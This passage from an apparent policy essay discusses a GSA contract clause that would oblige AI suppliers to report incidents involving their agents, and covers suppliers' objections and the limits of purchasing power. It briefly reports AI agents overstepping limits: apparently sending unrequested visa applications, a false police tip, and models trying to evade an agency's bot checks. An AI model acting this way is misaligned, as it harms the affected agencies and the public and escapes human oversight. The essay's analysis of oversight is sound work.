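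Frequent searches can also leave time to fix a problem before it recurs. If Anthropic had found the May visa application in June, it would have had about two months to repair the exercise before Claude sent the other 19.

Notice would also have gone to the right people. Under GSA's final clause, a supplier reports a violation to the contracting officer, who manages the purchase. If the Treasury buys a model and the same company's agent breaks into the Department of Education's systems, the Treasury's contracting officer is not a suitable person to notify.

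US law has a precedent for contract conditions that reach beyond the goods on sale. Since 2020, it has generally barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if they never use it for government work. Congress passed that ban, whereas a 2021 requirement for contractors' staff to be vaccinated rested on the president's general purchasing powers, and courts blocked it. A reporting clause is more closely connected to the buyer's interests, because it protects the government's own systems. A supplier could still challenge it, but explicit authority from Congress would make it easier to defend.

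### What suppliers object to

Many companies that sell AI to the government didn't build it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that a reseller can't force a model's developer to keep particular logs, restrict its staff's access or disclose how it configured the model. The Coalition, whose members sell to the government, asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a developer refuses to cooperate.

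This is fair to resellers, who would have no way of knowing what OpenAI's research models did. But if the reseller isn't liable and the developer hasn't signed the reporting terms, nobody has to report. GSA could solve this by having each developer sign the terms once, directly with the government. A reseller would then only have to check that the developer had signed.

Suppliers also objected to the scope of the June draft. Its requirements extended to developers and service providers "who may not be party to the prime contract", according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model.

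Bruce Andrews of Nvidia proposed that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and the final clause passes requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The principle works well for confidentiality, because whoever has the data can lose it, but not for agent incidents. Claude had received no government data when it sent the visa applications, and the only company that could have reported them was the one running the model. The obligation to report incidents should therefore fall on whoever runs the agent. That would also resolve PSC's complaint, since the developer of a downloaded model would have no obligation to report what someone else did with it.

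More broadly, industry groups worry about the cost of these terms. In April the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that burdensome terms can "drive companies out of the Government marketplace" and leave agencies less secure. According to Will (2026), the Alliance for Digital Innovation still thinks parts of the final clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

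The monthly search would take the most work of anything in the worked clause. Anthropic's wider search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both now done such searches, and a developer that checks new records each month won't have to search a year's worth after a scandal. OpenAI has also asked Congress for a notice law, so it can hardly consider the notice itself an unreasonable burden. A small company that runs no agents on the open internet would have almost nothing to search.

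Some objections to GSA's terms were about politics. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the main complaints from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. GSA removed most of that language but kept the right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and feared the government could use it to reject suppliers whose content it disliked.

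An unlimited right of suspension raises the same worry. An agency needs to be able to switch off a misbehaving agent it has bought without first giving reasons. But suspending a company's products because of something its research model did is a penalty, and the contract should name the conduct that justifies it. Otherwise a supplier might fear that officials would use an honest report as an excuse to act on some other grievance.

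### The limits of purchasing power

Few companies build the most advanced models, and the preference for American AI reduces the choice further. An agency that has built its work around one model can't easily replace it, so a threat to suspend the supplier may not be believable. The worked clause therefore starts with a daily deduction, which an agency could impose without disrupting its own services.

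The sums a contractor stands to lose may be too small to matter. Will reports that when the government terminates a contract for cause, GSA's final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1, and the cap on an order of that size would be 25 cents. Deductions should therefore be fixed amounts unrelated to the price, though a developer's wish to remain a government supplier will probably influence it more than any deduction.

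OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026) also encourages agencies to buy more off-the-shelf products, which usually come with the seller's standard terms. GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms, which an individual agency might struggle to do on its own.

Small agencies have the least bargaining power. A city police department that wants a few dozen chatbot accounts can accept the developer's terms or go without. Central purchasing helps, because state and local bodies can buy technology through some GSA contracts. The worked clause would also help, because it would cover every public system in the country once the federal government signed it. Under it, Philadelphia's police would have been entitled to notice of the false tip without buying anything from Anthropic.

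The government can also lose its contractual rights by ending a contract. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes how agencies were ordered early in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute with the Pentagon. Claude's visa applications followed in May and August. If the State Department had already cancelled its contracts by then, Anthropic would not have owed it notice under any current agreement. The seventh term is meant to cover this situation by keeping the duties in force for two years after a contract ends.

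A government cannot use a contract to bind a developer that has never sold it anything. Federal buyers would be unlikely to choose MiniMax or Z.ai, though both companies' models have tried to get past a US agency's bot checks. A foreign government may be in the same position with an American developer. Australia could put the worked clause in its own contracts, but a US contract that protected only American systems would not have required the developer to tell Services Australia about the agency's portal. Only a legal duty can bind developers whether or not they want a government's business.
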